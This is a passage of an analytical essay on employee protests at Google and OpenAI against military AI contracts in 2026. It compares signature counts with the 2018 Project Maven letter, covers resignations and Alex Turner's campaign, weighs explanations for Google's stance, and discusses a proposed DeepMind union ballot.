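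### Counting the protests

Before Hegseth's deadline, staff at Google and OpenAI began signing a joint open letter asking their companies to stand with Anthropic and refuse to supply AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reported more than 160 signatures from Google and 40 from OpenAI on 26 February. The total was close to 900 by 10 March. In April, when news of the Google deal leaked, about 600 Google employees signed another letter, and the number later reached about 1,000.

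The table compares these numbers with each company's workforce. Google's parent, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees in early 2018. Axios puts the recent figures at nearly 200,000 for Alphabet and under 10,000 for OpenAI.

| Letter | Signatures | Approximate share of workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | 4.7% |
| Joint letter, Google staff, 26 February 2026 | Over 160 | 0.1% |
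| Joint letter, OpenAI staff, 26 February 2026 | Over 40 | 0.4% or more |
| Joint letter, both companies, 10 March 2026 | Nearly 900 | 0.4% |
| Google, classified work, April 2026 | About 600 | 0.3% |
| The same letter, early May 2026 | About 1,000 | 0.5% |

The share of Google's staff who signed was about nine times higher in 2018. But most of Alphabet's employees don't build AI models, and the share among those who do must have been higher than 0.5%. If DeepMind had 6,000 employees and half of the 1,000 signatures came from there, about 8% of its staff would have signed. Nobody has published the real breakdown. Many people probably signed more than one letter, so the totals can't be added together.

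More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. They signed publicly but in a personal capacity, and several were senior enough for their employers to notice. They argued that punishing Anthropic would damage the whole American AI industry, a view that someone with no objection to military work could share.

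Very few people are known to have resigned. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left in March and said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, resigned in June. He knew of one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security at Google.

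Two more DeepMind researchers followed in October. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, Andreas Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no veto over how the Pentagon used its AI and to know little about that use. Sofia Liguori had worked on routing power through electrical grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she objected to Google's contracts with Israel as well as the Pentagon deal, and that she used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after Google announced it.

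In total, four people are known to have resigned from Google and one from OpenAI. The BBC reported that others had left or were preparing to, and some people must have left without giving their reasons. Even so, the pattern fits CSET's 2020 survey, in which very few AI professionals said they would resign.

### One researcher's account

Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* is the most detailed published account of an attempt to stop the Google deal. He writes that his campaign began in January 2026 with a different customer, the Department of Homeland Security, after its officers had shot people dead. He turned to military contracts when the Pentagon put pressure on Anthropic.

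Turner thought Google would ignore 100 ordinary engineers but might listen to a few people it could not replace. He organised a petition to Dean, which about 250 people in DeepMind and Google's research division signed within a day or two. He also recruited colleagues to sign the court brief, and wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and an internal review body. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, who, Turner says, never answered him. Senior managers told him that Google would not sign, but he learned from a group chat that it had.

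Much of this can be checked. Dean's signature is on the court brief, the New York Times reported on the petition while it was circulating, and Turner has published a general version of his proposal. Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. The New York Times also reported in March that Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google, partly because of Maven and its employees' signatures on the brief. Turner takes some credit for this hesitation, reasonably, since he had recruited several of the signers.

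His word is the only evidence for his account of private conversations, and he tells readers to weigh it accordingly. He met Dean for lunch but doesn't say what they discussed. He infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because otherwise the contract would probably have contained some binding limits. This inference is the weakest part of the account, since Dean could have threatened to resign and still failed to get them, just as Hassabis spent years seeking independence from Google without getting it.

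Turner's resignation is good evidence that he objected strongly. He had no new job when he wrote about it, and he had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. But he had been thinking since February that he might do better safety work elsewhere, and he guessed that without the deal he would have stayed only a few more months. The deal may mainly have made him leave sooner.

### Why Google backed down only once

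Two cases that differ in many ways are too few to isolate a single cause, but some of the proposed explanations fit the facts better than others.

Layoffs have probably made protest riskier. Laura Nolan, a former Google engineer who resigned over Maven, said that cost-cutting had weakened employees' influence and that companies hoped AI would replace some of them. In 2024, Google also fired staff who held sit-ins over its Israeli contract. Liguori said people at DeepMind feared retaliation, which Google says its policies forbid. The greater risk could explain why fewer people signed, but it is a poor explanation for the caution of leading researchers, whom rival companies were competing to hire and who could have found new jobs within weeks.

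Organising has also become harder. Laura Nolan said that after Maven, Google shut many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher told the reporter that many colleagues did not know about the deal and some had never heard of the letter against it. But Turner's petition shows that staff could still organise quickly, at least within DeepMind. Secrecy about timing may have mattered more. The Maven protesters had months to campaign against a contract that was already public and due for renewal, while the April letter appeared about a day before news that Google had signed.

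Google could also say that if it refused, the Pentagon would use its rivals' models, since they had accepted the same terms. Rivals could have replaced Google on Maven too, as Amazon and Microsoft were willing to take over. But Google had more to lose by refusing in 2026, when it would have given up a large and growing market to its closest competitors, than in 2018, when it gave up one small contract.

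By the time Google signed, companies faced a new legal risk. Hegseth had designated Anthropic, and the appeals court in Washington had declined to suspend the designation, although the California court's *Preliminary Injunction Order* had blocked the wider federal ban. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

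Google had started to change its mind before this threat, though, dropping its weapons pledge a year before Hegseth's ultimatum. It could also still turn down some military work. Bloomberg News reported that in February 2026 Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest for controlling drone swarms after an internal ethics review, and told the government that it lacked resources. There is no sign that the Pentagon punished it. Quietly refusing one project was evidently much safer than publicly refusing a standard clause, as Anthropic had done while the military already depended on its model.

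The type of product probably matters at least as much as any of these causes. Maven needed engineers to build something for the Pentagon, so they could delay it by refusing to work. Gemini already existed. Thousands of people had improved it for ordinary customers, and the military could use it even if they all objected. To withhold their labour from the Pentagon, they would have had to stop working on Gemini altogether. Liguori came to think they should have. HR NEWS quotes her in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* as saying, "We should have gone on strike this year."

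Google management's own views had also changed. In 2018 its leaders gave up a military contract that many of them were uneasy about, but by 2026 they were telling staff that the company "proudly" worked with the military. Protest works best on managers who are already undecided. After the protests at OpenAI, the company apologized and promised new terms, but customers were also cancelling their subscriptions, so it is hard to tell how much of this was due to staff.

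### Choosing a sponsor and staying with one

A professor who applies for a DARPA grant has chosen a military sponsor. Liguori, by contrast, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity, when Google's pledge against weapons was still in force, and found out three years later that her employer had a classified contract with the Pentagon. Her decision to join and her first two years there are therefore not evidence of whether she would have worked for a military.

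Leaving a job usually costs more than turning one down. Suppose a researcher had two offers of $500,000 a year in 2023 and would have given up $100,000 a year to avoid military work. She chose the company without military contracts, but in 2026 it signs one. If she leaves now, she loses $300,000 in shares that she would receive by next spring, so she stays, even though her opinion of military work hasn't changed. She may resign once the shares arrive, so a count of resignations in the first few months would not include her.

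Silence is even harder to interpret. About 199,000 of Alphabet's employees did not sign the April letter. Some approve of military work, and others don't care, are afraid, have never heard of the deal, or think letters are useless. An open letter sets a minimum for the number of objectors but doesn't show how many people disagree with them. Even Dean, who signed the brief, has stayed at Google, perhaps because he believes he can do more good there.

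Anthropic also had a military customer and allowed its model to be used in offensive cyber operations, but its staff did not publicly revolt. They may have approved of the work, trusted the two limits, or been too busy to think about it. Their silence in February is easier to understand, because their managers had already taken the position that staff at Google and OpenAI were asking for.

In October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force coordinates federal agencies, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains that it will not operate as a research laboratory. None of its announced duties involves funding or hiring researchers. Its members include Emil Michael, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, and it has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

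A union ballot at DeepMind may soon provide better evidence of staff opinion than the letters. On 12 November two British unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that settles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The ballot would cover about 1,000 people in product-focused jobs. DeepMind says it has listened to staff on both sides and acted in good faith. A ballot would count opponents as well as supporters, and staff could vote without their managers finding out how they voted. But the vote would be on whether to have a union, and some staff might want one for better pay without objecting to Pentagon contracts.
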